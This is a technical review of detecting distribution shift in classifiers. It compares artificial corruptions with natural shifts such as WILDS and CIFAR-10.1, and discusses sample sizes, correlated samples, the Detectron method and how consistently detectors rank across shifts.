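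The next table shows roughly how many target images a single KS test needs for its 5% threshold to fall to the size of the true gap. It assumes normal distributions and a very large source sample.

| σ | Standard deviation of one pixel after noise | n needed | Standard deviation of neighbour difference after noise | n needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.01 | 1.6 billion | 19.03 | 4 million |
| 10 | 60.8 | 170,000 | 23.7 | 650 |
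| 100 | 116.6 | 77 | 142.7 | 13 |

With medium noise, one of two simple representations requires a sample more than 250 times as large as the other. Real pixel values aren't normally distributed, so the exact numbers will differ, but the reason for the gap would remain.

This weakens one popular counterexample to the claim. BBSD, which tests the classifier's outputs, almost never detected the weakest noise, even with 10,000 images, so that shift seems harder to detect than a change of hospital. But half of those experiments used MNIST, where black pixels make even weak noise easy to find in the raw images. A KS test on raw pixels would need a few hundred images at most if the noise affected all of them.

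Partial knock-out is the better counterexample, because T is small and no choice of representation can help much.

The detector matters just as much for standard corruptions. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) trained a small network to tell older images in a stream from more recent ones, and treated its success as evidence of a shift. This method detected every corruption in CIFAR-10-C and in the matching version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A competing method never detected three of the corruptions in one collection and one in the other.

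### Do researchers choose larger shifts?

Artificial shifts are often easier to detect because they change the data so much. Noise with σ = 100 nearly doubles the standard deviation of a typical pixel, and the all-zeros target leaves out nine of ten classes. In the main retinal experiments by Koch and colleagues, the shifted data came from one patient group instead of the full mix of patients.

Experiments have isolated the effect of a shift's size for both artificial and natural shifts. Rabanser and colleagues varied only the noise, and BBSD's detection rate at n = 1,000 rose from 0.10 to 0.87. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the share of real images from a given scanner or site and found that milder shifts needed larger samples to detect.

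*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) provides related evidence on classifier accuracy. It measured how far each ImageNet-C corruption moved the means and variances of a classifier's internal features. Within one kind of corruption, this distance predicted the classifier's accuracy to within one or two percentage points. Predictions for one kind based on another in the same family were off by 5 to 15 points, so the size of a shift in one representation explains much, but not all, of its effect on accuracy.

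None of this shows that artificial shifts are generally larger than natural ones. Showing that would require a survey of natural shifts measured on the same scale, including the small changes that hospitals see from month to month. Published natural benchmarks are a poor substitute because researchers tend to pick shifts large enough to be interesting.

### Moving every sample in the same direction

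Tests that compare averages should detect a consistent change much sooner than one that differs from photograph to photograph. A filter that darkens every photograph by ten grey levels lowers the average by ten levels, but the average stays the same if half of the photographs get darker and half get brighter by the same amount.

Schneider and colleagues ran a control that isolates this effect, though they tested adaptation rather than detection. Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each internal feature using its mean and variance in the training data. The researchers replaced those values with the mean and variance of the new images. If a shift mainly moves and stretches the features, this correction should restore much of the lost accuracy.

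It did so on ImageNet-C when all the images in a group had the same corruption. The researchers then shuffled the corruptions and severities together, and the benefit almost disappeared. The table gives error rates for a standard ResNet-50 classifier.

| Target images | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 60.8% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions and severities shuffled | 61.1% | 60.9% |
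| ImageNet-R (paintings, sketches and other renditions) | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual poses and settings) | 78.2% | 76.0% |

The images in the first two rows have the same kinds of damage and nearly the same starting error, so the consistency of the damage must account for most of the difference. The ObjectNet results are more like those for the shuffled images. The error stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs on which standard classifiers fail.

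Shuffling would probably make most detectors need more images without preventing them from detecting the shift. Suppose 15 corruptions each move the average feature vector by the same distance d, in directions at right angles to one another. Mixing them equally moves the overall average by only d/√15, so a test on averages needs about 15 times as many images as for a single corruption. But the mixture also spreads the features out, which a test sensitive to spread could still detect, and a domain classifier could learn to recognise several of the corruptions separately. Running the detectors on the shuffled images would test this prediction.

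Whether an alteration is consistent also depends on the representation. Adversarial changes, for example, nearly cancel out in the pixels but add up in the classifier's output.

Even the uniform corruptions of ImageNet-C don't move every network's features consistently. For the larger of two classifiers pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same correction raised the benchmark's error score from 45.7% to 47.3%. Schneider and colleagues conclude that training on so much data can remove the shift in means and variances. A detector that compares average features from such a network might therefore measure a smaller difference.

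Natural shifts can also be consistent, since a new scanner affects every image that passes through it. Other natural shifts combine several changes. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a wildlife-camera dataset with new camera locations and some animals much rarer than others. In the paper's tests of classifiers, combined shifts usually did more damage than single ones, and most of the damage tended to come from the hardest shift in the combination.

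A combination of shifts isn't necessarily harder to detect than a single shift, because a detector only has to find one of the changes. With 100 images, BBSD detected image changes combined with knock-out better than it detected either alone. A combination is harder to detect only if its parts cancel out in the numbers the detector uses.

### Leaving the range of real data

A photograph covered in heavy noise looks unlike any image in a clean dataset, whereas reweighting keeps every target image within the range of the source. Koch and colleagues used the outlier detector ODIN to isolate the effect of leaving that range. ODIN rejected most images of the digit five only when the source contained no fives.

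That experiment tested images one at a time. A test on a whole batch can also detect shifts within the source's range, so whether a shift goes outside that range should matter less. In the retinal study, images too poor to interpret were easier to detect than a change in the share of women. But the poor-quality images and the women's images also differ in how much they stand out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of range on batch tests.

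Artificial edits also differ in how much they disturb low-level statistics. *TASTE* (2026) contrasts the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C with CIFAR-10-P, a collection of translations, rotations and similar perturbations that often leave pixel statistics relatively unchanged. A detector that responds to brightness or fine texture could do well on CIFAR-10-C but badly on CIFAR-10-P.

Natural collections carry low-level traces too. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to recognise which of three large web collections a photograph came from. A network trained on a million images from each collection was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they drew all three "collections" from a single one, so the network could only memorise its training images, which does not help it classify new ones.

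With an accuracy of 84.7%, this network would make a very sensitive test. It would classify at least four of five photographs correctly 83% of the time, compared with 4.5% for guessing. Five new photographs would therefore usually be enough to detect that the collections differ, although the network needed three million images for training. Other collections were harder to tell apart, with accuracy falling to 62.8% for the most similar three.

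People shown images from the same three collections identified the right collection only 45.4% of the time, while a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, inferred from this that the networks weren't relying mainly on content. They found that the collections contain images of different original sizes, and that resizing them to a common size leaves traces of the original. Networks could still tell the datasets apart when the images were computer-generated and had no meaningful content.

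Adding noise or changing the colours does not reliably remove these traces. Liu and He took the networks' success after such changes as evidence that the networks were using content, but the newer experiments make that inference doubtful.

When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the photographs by content instead, using features from the self-supervised network DINOv2, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance. The collections could still differ in content, because clustering finds the largest groupings in the features, such as landscapes and portraits, and can miss smaller differences between collections. Liu and He also trained a simple classifier on self-supervised features and reached about 78% accuracy, though those features may have kept some of the resizing traces.

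Low-level traces can make a shift easy to detect. But they are also common in data from different sources, so a detector may score well on a benchmark built from two natural collections by picking up differences in how the files were resized.

### Independent samples

Benchmarks usually draw target images at random from a large pool. A real clinic receives several images from one patient, then several from the next, often taken by the same person on the same machine, so the images share much of their information.

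Suppose each breast exam contributes four images, and any two images from the same exam have a correlation of 0.5 on the score that a detector tests. The average of n such images is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + 3 × 0.5) independent ones, so 1,000 images give the same precision as 400 independent ones. Detecting a given shift therefore takes 2.5 times as many images as it would if they were independent.

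Ignoring the clustering can make the detector look better than it is. If source and target both consist of such exams, a test on averages that treats the images as independent would raise false alarms more than 20% of the time instead of 5%. It would also detect more real shifts, and without a clustered no-shift control, the higher alarm rate could be mistaken for greater power.

Roschewitz and colleagues dealt with this in their mammography data by keeping one exam per patient and always sampling the four images together. For the MMD test, they also shuffled whole exams between source and target, because shuffling single images would have produced too many false alarms. They did not compare clustered samples with independent ones, so their results don't measure how much clustering worsens detection.

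Rabanser and colleagues left correlated data as an open problem, which also affects natural benchmarks. Ginsberg and colleagues, for example, drew their target sets at random from the shifted data too. Independent sampling helps explain why both kinds of benchmark are easier than deployment, but not why artificial benchmarks would be easier than natural ones.

### How much natural shifts vary

Some natural shifts are easy to detect. Roschewitz and colleagues used retinal images from India, France and the United States, ranging from high-quality photographs to phone pictures. With 250 images, their method detected changes in the mix of sites every time. Rabanser and colleagues also detected a clear difference between photographs of the same objects taken from opposite sides, although this shift is only partly natural because they chose how to split the angles.

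Many tests can barely detect other natural shifts. Researchers built CIFAR-10.1 by repeating the original CIFAR-10 collection process as closely as they could. With 50 images, several of the detectors that Ginsberg and colleagues compared flagged the shift no more often than their false-alarm rate. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) found clear evidence of a shift by comparing 1,500 of the new images with 8,500 original ones in a learned representation. Some methods need far more data than others to detect this shift.

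A shift can be missing from one set of statistics, so unchanged feature means and variances don't mean that two datasets are the same. Standard classifiers are less accurate on ImageNetV2, a similar attempt to repeat the collection of ImageNet, than on the original. But Schneider and colleagues gained nothing by correcting these statistics on ImageNetV2, and they took this as evidence that there was no systematic shift to correct.

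Artificial and natural shifts overlap in how hard they are to detect, so knowing only that a shift is artificial is not much help in predicting how many samples a detector will need. Heavy artificial noise and a natural change of hospital can both be easy to detect, while removing a tenth of a class's examples and carefully recreating a dataset can both produce shifts that are hard to detect.

### What a fair comparison would have to match

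A fair comparison would use the same source data and model, and give each detector the same number of source and target images, the same clustering and the same false-alarm rate. It would also have to match the size of the shifts, which is harder.

One way to measure the size of a shift is to train a domain classifier on plenty of source and target images. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + T)/2, where T is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A classifier that is right 60% of the time on new images therefore shows that T is at least 0.20. A researcher could adjust the severity of an artificial shift until a classifier can tell its images from the source images as accurately as it can for a natural shift.

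Researchers can also adjust the size of natural shifts. If the classifier tells two hospitals apart with 95% accuracy, T is at least 0.90. A target with 10% of its images from the new hospital and the rest from the old one then has a T of at least 0.09, close to the T from removing one of ten equal classes. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the shares of real scanners and sites this way, but they didn't match the results to artificial shifts.

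Even if both shifts had the same T, the natural one would be easier to detect in this example, because it adds images from a new hospital while the artificial one only removes a class. A detector that could recognise every image from the new hospital would need a sample of about 16 images for an 80% chance of seeing at least one from there. A detector looking for a missing class would need at least 29, because smaller samples often lack that class by chance.

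The comparison should therefore pair artificial and natural shifts that both stay within the source's range or both leave it, and measure their size in several representations, including at least pixels, general image features and classifier outputs. It should also include several kinds of artificial shift. For classifier accuracy, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict performance on natural shifts much better than others.

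If artificial shifts were still easier to detect after all this matching, the next experiment could be modeled on the shuffled version of ImageNet-C, applying a different alteration to each image while keeping the domain classifier's accuracy the same. This would show how much of the remaining advantage comes from moving every sample in the same direction.

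## What do natural-shift suites such as WILDS contain, and can they test detectors?

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets in which the source and target data come from different hospitals, cameras, years or other settings. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled it to measure how much accuracy models lose under natural shifts. It can also test shift detectors, though researchers have to choose the samples and the no-shift control themselves.

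Every example belongs to a domain, such as a hospital or a camera. In domain generalization, source and target share no domains, so the model is tested on hospitals or cameras that were not in its training data. In subpopulation shift, only the proportions of the domains change. Hybrid datasets combine the two. For example, the target may contain the same regions as the source but different years.

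| Dataset | Type | What the model predicts | Domains | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Domain generalization | Animal species in a photo | 323 cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Domain generalization | Tumour in a tissue image | 5 hospitals | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Domain generalization | Genetic treatment of cells | 51 experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
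| OGB-MolPCBA | Domain generalization | Biological activity of a molecule | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Domain generalization | Position of wheat heads | 47 imaging sessions | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Subpopulation | Toxicity of an online comment | 16 demographic groups | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Hybrid | Land use in a satellite image | 16 years, 5 regions | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
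| PovertyMap | Hybrid | Wealth of an area | 23 countries, urban and rural | Lower of urban and rural correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Hybrid | Star rating of a review | Thousands of reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Hybrid | Next token in a program | 8,421 code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The "without shift" column mixes several comparisons. For Camelyon17, iWildCam and Py150, it gives the score on held-out data from the source. But a model can also score lower on target data because that data is harder. Wheat heads, for instance, are harder to tell apart where they grow densely. For RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture of source and target data and tested both models on the target. For CivilComments and Amazon, the column gives the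 average over all comments or reviews.

In CivilComments, each demographic group makes up a similar share of the training and test sets, so the full test set is probably close to the source distribution, and a detector should rarely raise an alarm on it. The 36-point gap appears only when the worst-served group is compared with the average. To create a shifted target, a researcher would have to select the comments that mention one group, which is subpopulation reweighting.

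### Hospitals, cameras and satellites

Camelyon17 consists of about 450,000 small image patches from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues trained classifiers on three hospitals, tuned them on the fourth and kept the fifth as the target. Accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% on the fourth hospital and 70.3% on the fifth. When they moved one of the ten target slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the drop in accuracy wasn't just because the target patches were harder to classify.

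The researchers picked the fifth hospital as the target because its patches looked the most distinctive. Detectors respond to differences in appearance, so a shift to this hospital is probably easier to detect than a shift to an average one. The researchers also balanced tumour and normal patches in every split, which removes the change in prevalence that a new hospital might bring.

iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from automatic cameras that heat or motion triggers. The source has 243 cameras and the target has 48 others, with new backgrounds, lighting and mixes of animals. The main score is macro F1. A class's F1 score combines the share of its examples that the model finds with the share of predictions for that class that are correct, and macro F1 averages these scores so that a rare species counts as much as a common one. It fell from 47.0 to 31.0, while ordinary accuracy fell only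 from 75.7% to 71.6%. The same shift can therefore look severe or mild depending on the measure.

FMoW tests land-use classifiers on satellite images. The source images date from 2002 to 2013 and the target images from 2016 to 2018. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.0%, but in Africa it fell from 69.1% to 32.3%. Africa was one of the easiest regions in the older images and by far the hardest in the newer ones, so neither region nor time alone explains the drop.

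*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. Detectors can use all of this data, but the added examples don't always come from new domains. Camelyon17 gained three million patches from the same five hospitals, while iWildCam gained 819,120 photographs from 3,215 new cameras.

Experiments with the unlabelled data also showed how much the harm from a shift depends on the model. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network first without labels on patches from the target hospital, then with labels on the source data. It reached 91.4% accuracy on the target and 92.3% on the source. With ordinary training, target accuracy was 70.8%. A detector that tests raw pixels would give the same result for both models, although the shift seriously harms only one of them.

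### Why WILDS has few harmless shifts

Koh and colleagues accepted a dataset only if the shift was realistic, if the training data gave models a reasonable chance of coping with it, and if it substantially lowered the performance of standard models. Several realistic shifts failed the last condition:

| Data left out | Source | Target | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K driving photos | Day and night | No daytime photos | Rose from 87.1% to 89.7% |
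| BDD100K driving photos | New York | California | Fell from 87.9% to 86.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 2000 to 2013 | 2014 to 2018 | At most 1.1 points below a model trained on the newer reviews |
| Yelp reviews | 2006 to 2013 | 2014 to 2019 | At most 3.1 points below a model trained on the newer reviews |

They also left out a split of Yelp reviews by reviewer. The model was right on 71.5% of reviews overall and 56.0% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. With only 25 reviews per reviewer, chance would put the 10th percentile at 60.1% even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. Some of the 18-point gap in the Amazon dataset must also be due to chance.

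Other datasets had large gaps that the shift didn't clearly cause. The Stanford AI Lab's announcement of WILDS gives examples from policing and computational biology. In records of New York police stops, models that predicted whether a pedestrian had a weapon were much less precise for Black pedestrians than for white ones. A model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better for them, so a mismatch between training and test data was not the problem. In the biology dataset, which covers where proteins bind to DNA, training was unstable and some cell types were much harder than others.

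These choices were sensible for testing whether models are robust, but they are less suitable for testing detectors. When nearly every shift is harmful, a detector that reacts to any change scores as well as one that reacts only to harmful changes. Researchers need some harmless shifts to count how often a detector raises an unwanted alarm.

The datasets rejected from WILDS could supply shifts that do little or no harm to accuracy. The BDD100K target without daytime photos is much darker than the source, so a detector that tests pixels would almost certainly raise an alarm, yet the classifier's accuracy rose by 2.6 points. The WILDS validation data also include a few milder shifts. On FMoW images from 2013 to 2016, average accuracy was only 1.7 points lower than on older validation images, although it fell by about 10 points in the worst region.

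### Building a detection test

The researcher trains the deployed classifier on the source training data and then needs three more sets of examples: held-out source data for the detector to compare against, separate held-out source data for the no-shift control, and target data. The training examples are a poor comparison because classifiers are usually more confident on examples they were trained on, and BBSD could report that difference in confidence as a shift.

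Ginsberg and colleagues followed this plan with Camelyon17 and two other datasets. For tests that assume independent samples, they compared each small target sample with 1,000 held-out source images, or with 120 patients in a smaller medical dataset. They set the alarm threshold for their own detector by running it on 100 held-out source samples and taking the value that only 5% of the runs exceeded.

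The hardest part is finding a control that differs from the target only in the shift. In the official Camelyon17 split, the held-out source patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, while the target patches come from new slides at a new hospital. A detector could therefore raise an alarm because the slides are new, even if the hospitals were identical. A better control would be a set of whole slides, say two from each source hospital, with the classifier trained on the rest. WILDS records which slide each patch came from, so this is easy.

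The held-out source photographs in iWildCam come from the training cameras on other days, so they show how a detector reacts to a new day but not to a new camera. FMoW has a better control because its held-out older images and its target images both come from locations absent from the training data. Comparing these two sets of images isolates the change over time much more cleanly.

### Patches and frames are not independent

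Koh and colleagues cut Camelyon17 slides into patches 96 pixels wide at steps of 32 pixels, so neighboring patches in a row share two thirds of their pixels. Patches from the same slide also share a patient, a stain and a scan, even when they don't overlap.

This reduces precision just as it does for the four images of a breast exam, but a slide can supply thousands of patches. If n patches come in equal numbers from S slides, and the scores of two patches from the same slide have a correlation of ρ, the average score is only as precise as the average of this many independent patches:

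n_eff = 1 / [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ/S]

As n grows with the number of slides fixed, n_eff approaches S/ρ. With ten slides and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 85,054 target patches provide no more information than 100 independent ones. Adding slides would raise this limit.

The next table shows the effect on false alarms, assuming the hospitals don't differ at all. The test compares the average score of 1,000 source patches from 30 slides with that of target patches from ten new slides. It treats every patch as independent, although the correlation is again 0.1.

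| Target patches | False-alarm rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 48% |

Correlation between patches from the same slide has little effect on small random samples, because their patches come from many slides. But a real laboratory scans one slide at a time, so its first ten patches would probably all come from the same slide and carry only about as much information as five independent ones. A benchmark that imitates this should draw both its target samples and its control samples one slide at a time. If it also sets the threshold from such control samples, and there are enough control slides, the false-alarm rate will be about right despite the correlation.

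Repeating the draw 100 times doesn't solve the problem if all 100 samples come from the same ten slides. The variation between repeats then shows how much the result depends on the choice of patches, but not how much it would change with other slides.

Photographs in iWildCam have a similar structure. A passing animal triggers a burst of nearly identical frames, and every frame from a camera shows the same background. Koh and colleagues kept each burst within a single split, so near-copies don't appear in both source and target. A random target sample can still contain several frames of one animal. It will also over-represent the busiest cameras, since cameras took between 1 and 8,494 photographs each, with a median of 194. Keeping one frame per burst removes the near-copies but not the shared backgrounds.

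iWildCam may not even contain a shift, because the researchers assigned cameras to the source and target at random. New cameras have new backgrounds, so the photographs differ in distribution, and a test that treats photographs as independent will raise an alarm if it has enough of them. But the cameras in both sets are random samples from the same collection, so a valid test that treats each camera as one observation should raise an alarm only 5% of the time. The test on photographs is more useful for a park that has just installed one new camera, because the classifier does get worse on unfamiliar backgrounds.

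### Recreated datasets and heart patients

Some natural benchmarks consist of a single pair of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. Recht and colleagues made CIFAR-10.1 as a re-creation of CIFAR-10, with only about 2,000 photographs. Classifiers are several percentage points less accurate on the new images, although nobody tried to make them different. The small size limits what a detection test can show, because a hundred samples of 50 images would use each photograph 2.5 times on average, so the samples would overlap.

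ImageNetV2 has three versions, each with ten images per class for 1,000 classes. The versions differ in how readily human annotators recognised the labelled object. Classifiers lose much accuracy on one version but almost none on the one with the most recognisable objects. A detector test could use all three to compare related shifts that reduce accuracy by different amounts.

The heart disease data from the UCI repository, a public archive of machine-learning datasets, cover 920 patients from hospitals in the United States, Hungary and Switzerland. They provide one of the few natural pairs with tabular data. In the Swiss file, every cholesterol value is 0, so the measurement must be missing. Unless researchers remove or fill in that column, a detector can detect the shift from how the hospital recorded its data rather than from any difference in the patients' health.

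### Fixed strength, mixed causes and few domains

Researchers can vary the size of a shift between hospitals only by mixing source and target images, but some datasets contain natural shifts of a few different sizes. In FMoW, average accuracy was 53.0% over the whole target period but 48.1% in its last year, so researchers could test a detector on one year at a time. In iWildCam, they could treat each target camera with enough photographs as a separate target, and some of these cameras differ more from the source than others.

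FMoW also shows how several causes can overlap. Between the older and newer images, cities grew and a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014. Accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp drop when the sensor arrived, so the researchers suspect other causes. A detector could still respond mainly to the sensor, and its alarm would then coincide with a real loss of accuracy without having detected the cause.

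The number of domains limits how well any result generalizes to new ones. Suppose a detector succeeded on all five Camelyon17 hospitals, each used in turn as the target. Even if those were five independent trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate at other hospitals would run from 48% to 100%. Success on all 48 target cameras in iWildCam would put the lower limit at 93%.

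## Do natural shifts rank detectors differently?

Detector rankings vary from one natural shift to another, so there is no single natural ranking to compare with the artificial one. A detector that reliably catches a change of hospital can miss a re-created set of photographs, and vice versa. It is harder to say whether the detectors that do best on natural shifts as a group differ from those that do best on artificial ones, because few studies have run the same detectors on both.

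Ginsberg and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of natural shifts. They ran nine detectors on CIFAR-10.1, the new hospital in Camelyon17 and the UCI heart disease data. Two of the nine are versions of their own method, Detectron.

### How Detectron works

Detectron tests whether a new classifier can disagree with the deployed one on the target sample while still performing well on source data. For inputs that resemble the training data, the training labels leave little room for disagreement. For unfamiliar inputs, the new classifier can change its answers without making more mistakes on the source. The procedure has five steps:

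1. Copy the deployed classifier f and train the copy, g, on the labelled source data and the target sample together. On source examples, g learns the correct label. On target examples, it learns to give any answer except f's.
2. Stop if g's accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than 5%.
3. Set aside the target examples on which g now disagrees with f, and train another copy on the rest. Continue until five copies are finished or no target examples remain.
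4. Compute φ, the share of the target sample on which at least one copy disagrees with f.
5. Raise an alarm if φ is above the threshold that only 5% of 100 control runs exceed. Each control run repeats the procedure on a fresh source sample of the same size.

With N classes, and with ŷ_c as the probability that g gives to class c, the loss on a target example is

ℓ̃ = −[1/(N − 1)] Σ_{c ≠ f(x)} log ŷ_c

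This term is smallest when g gives no probability to f's answer and spreads it evenly over the other classes. The total loss multiplies the term by λ = 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of target examples. With 50 target images, disagreeing on all of them is worth 50/51, slightly less than getting one more source example right, so agreement on the source takes priority.

The control runs are necessary because Detectron measures disagreement on the same examples that it trained on. The supporting theory uses fresh examples instead. If p = q, the chance that g disagrees more often on n fresh target examples than on n fresh source examples is at most

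½[1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ]

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10 this is 0.41, so a higher probability would prove that the distributions differ. But estimating that probability would mean holding back some of the ten target examples, and the researchers wanted to use all of them for training. The price is computation, since 100 control runs with up to five classifiers each require up to 500 short training runs for each sample size. A developer can finish these before deployment.

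The second version of Detectron uses entropy, which is high when a prediction is spread over many classes. For each example, it averages the predictions of f and its copies and computes the entropy of the average. It runs a KS test on these entropies and sets its alarm threshold from control runs in the same way.

### Three natural shifts, three winners

The other seven detectors include BBSD, a domain classifier and deep-kernel MMD, which learns its kernel. Two more use a deep ensemble, a set of classifiers trained separately for the same task. One counts the examples on which the members don't all agree, and the other tests the entropy of their average prediction. Relative Mahalanobis distance compares how far an example's features lie from the known classes with how far they lie from the source data as a whole. H-divergence compares how well a model can fit the pooled samples with how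 well it can fit each sample separately.

Ginsberg and colleagues ran each detector on 100 random target samples of 10, 20 and 50 examples, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives detection rates for the samples of 50. The numbers in brackets rank the seven baselines, and tied detectors share the average of their ranks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | UCI heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
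| Detectron, entropy | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.74 (1) | 0.13 (7) | 0.32 (6) |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.68 (2) | 0.82 (3) | 0.64 (3) |
| BBSD | 0.12 (3) | 0.87 (2) | 0.46 (4) |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 0.05 (4) | 0.69 (4) | 0.27 (7) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.04 (6) | 0.89 (1) | 0.66 (2) |
| Domain classifier | 0.04 (6) | 0.59 (5) | 0.98 (1) |
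| H-divergence | 0.04 (6) | 0.23 (6) | 0.37 (5) |

Each dataset has a different best baseline. Ensemble disagreement beat BBSD by 62 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and lost to it by 74 points on Camelyon17. The standard errors are at most 5 points, so sampling noise can't explain the reversal. The domain classifier's detection rate was no better than the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10.1 but nearly perfect on the heart data.

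The two ensemble detectors use the same kind of ensemble, but on Camelyon17 disagreement scores 0.13 and entropy scores 0.82. The new hospital clearly changed the networks' predictions, but presumably in similar ways, so the networks still agreed with each other. On CIFAR-10.1, which has more ordinary images and ten classes, the networks disagreed more often than before.

The domain classifier's success on the heart data may be partly due to its model. On this dataset, the researchers used gradient-boosted trees for Detectron and the domain classifier, and a small neural network for the other baselines. Trees often do better than neural networks on tabular data, so the result doesn't show that domain classifiers in general detect this shift well.

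Detectron ranks first on all three datasets, but at n = 10 it leads ensemble entropy on CIFAR-10.1 by only 0.37 to 0.33, well within the error. The researchers who ran this comparison also developed Detectron, so a comparison by another group would be stronger evidence.

### How closely do the rankings agree?

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Kendall's tau-b instead counts pairs of detectors. Between CIFAR-10.1 and Camelyon17, 8 pairs keep their order and 10 reverse it, while the other 3 are tied on CIFAR-10.1. This gives

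τ = (8 − 10)/√(18 × 21) = −0.10

The next table gives both measures for the seven baselines at n = 50.

| Datasets compared | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 and Camelyon17 | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| CIFAR-10.1 and UCI heart disease | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Camelyon17 and UCI heart disease | 0.43 | 0.33 |

These correlations are imprecise because they compare only seven detectors. At that sample size, Spearman's correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these comes close. On CIFAR-10.1, four of the seven detectors flag the shift only about as often as they raise false alarms, so the order of those four is uninformative.

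The result also depends on which detectors are included. Leaving out ensemble disagreement changes the correlation between CIFAR-10.1 and Camelyon17 from −0.19 to 0.33. Adding the two versions of Detectron to the original seven changes it to 0.46. The large reversals between particular detectors are therefore better evidence than any of the correlations.

### The same detectors on artificial and natural shifts

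Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested seven detectors on 18 shifts from ImageNet. Sixteen are artificial: noise, rotation, zooming out and adversarial changes at various strengths. The other two use unedited photographs. ImageNet-A contains hard images, and ImageNet-O contains objects that don't belong to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The paper gives separate scores for only four shifts, and noise and rotation appear only in the average over all 18. The detectors can't be ranked on ImageNet-A, because all of them scored 98 or 100 out of 100 with just ten images. That leaves one natural shift, ImageNet-O, to compare with two artificial ones, a mild zoom and a weak FGSM attack.

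The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), the percent chance that the detector rates a shifted window of images as more likely to be shifted than an unshifted one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing. The features come from just before the classifier's final layer, and the last column shows the paper's own detector.

| Shift | Window size | KS on classifier outputs | KS on features | MMD on features | Confidence thresholds |
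|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 20 | 70 | 97 | 95 | 84 |
| ImageNet-O | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Zoom to 90% | 20 | 53 | 25 | 54 | 69 |
| Zoom to 90% | 200 | 91 | 35 | 28 | 76 |
| FGSM attack | 20 | 47 | 32 | 57 | 77 |
| FGSM attack | 200 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 99 |

The detectors' ranking does change. On ImageNet-O, the KS test on features beat the KS test on outputs when the windows were small, but it was far behind on the zoom and the attack at 200 images. It scored at least 85 on ImageNet-O at every window size and at most 56 on the zoom. MMD on features scored only 18 on the zoom with 1,000 images, meaning unshifted windows usually looked more suspicious than zoomed ones.

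The complete rankings are much less stable. Across all seven detectors, Spearman's correlation between the ImageNet-O and zoom rankings is between −0.19 and −0.04 for windows of 10, 100 and 200 images, but 0.82 for windows of 50. This jump is probably noise. The researchers used 15 random splits, and if each score compares 15 shifted windows with 15 unshifted ones, the score of a detector performing at chance has a standard error of about 11 points.

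With a ResNet-50 classifier and 100 images, the KS test on outputs averaged 89 over all 18 shifts, and the KS test on features averaged 75. But 16 of the 18 shifts are artificial, and most of those change how an image looks rather than what it shows. A developer who relied on the average could therefore pick the wrong detector for new kinds of object.

A second comparison, in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026), showed much more agreement. They scored single images with 14 outlier detectors that need no examples of the shift, using the same type of network throughout. The targets included the artificial ImageNet-C and two natural sets, ImageNetV2 (the re-created test set) and ImageNet-R (the set of renditions).

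| Comparison of the 14 detectors | Spearman |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R | 0.71 |
| ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R | 0.76 |

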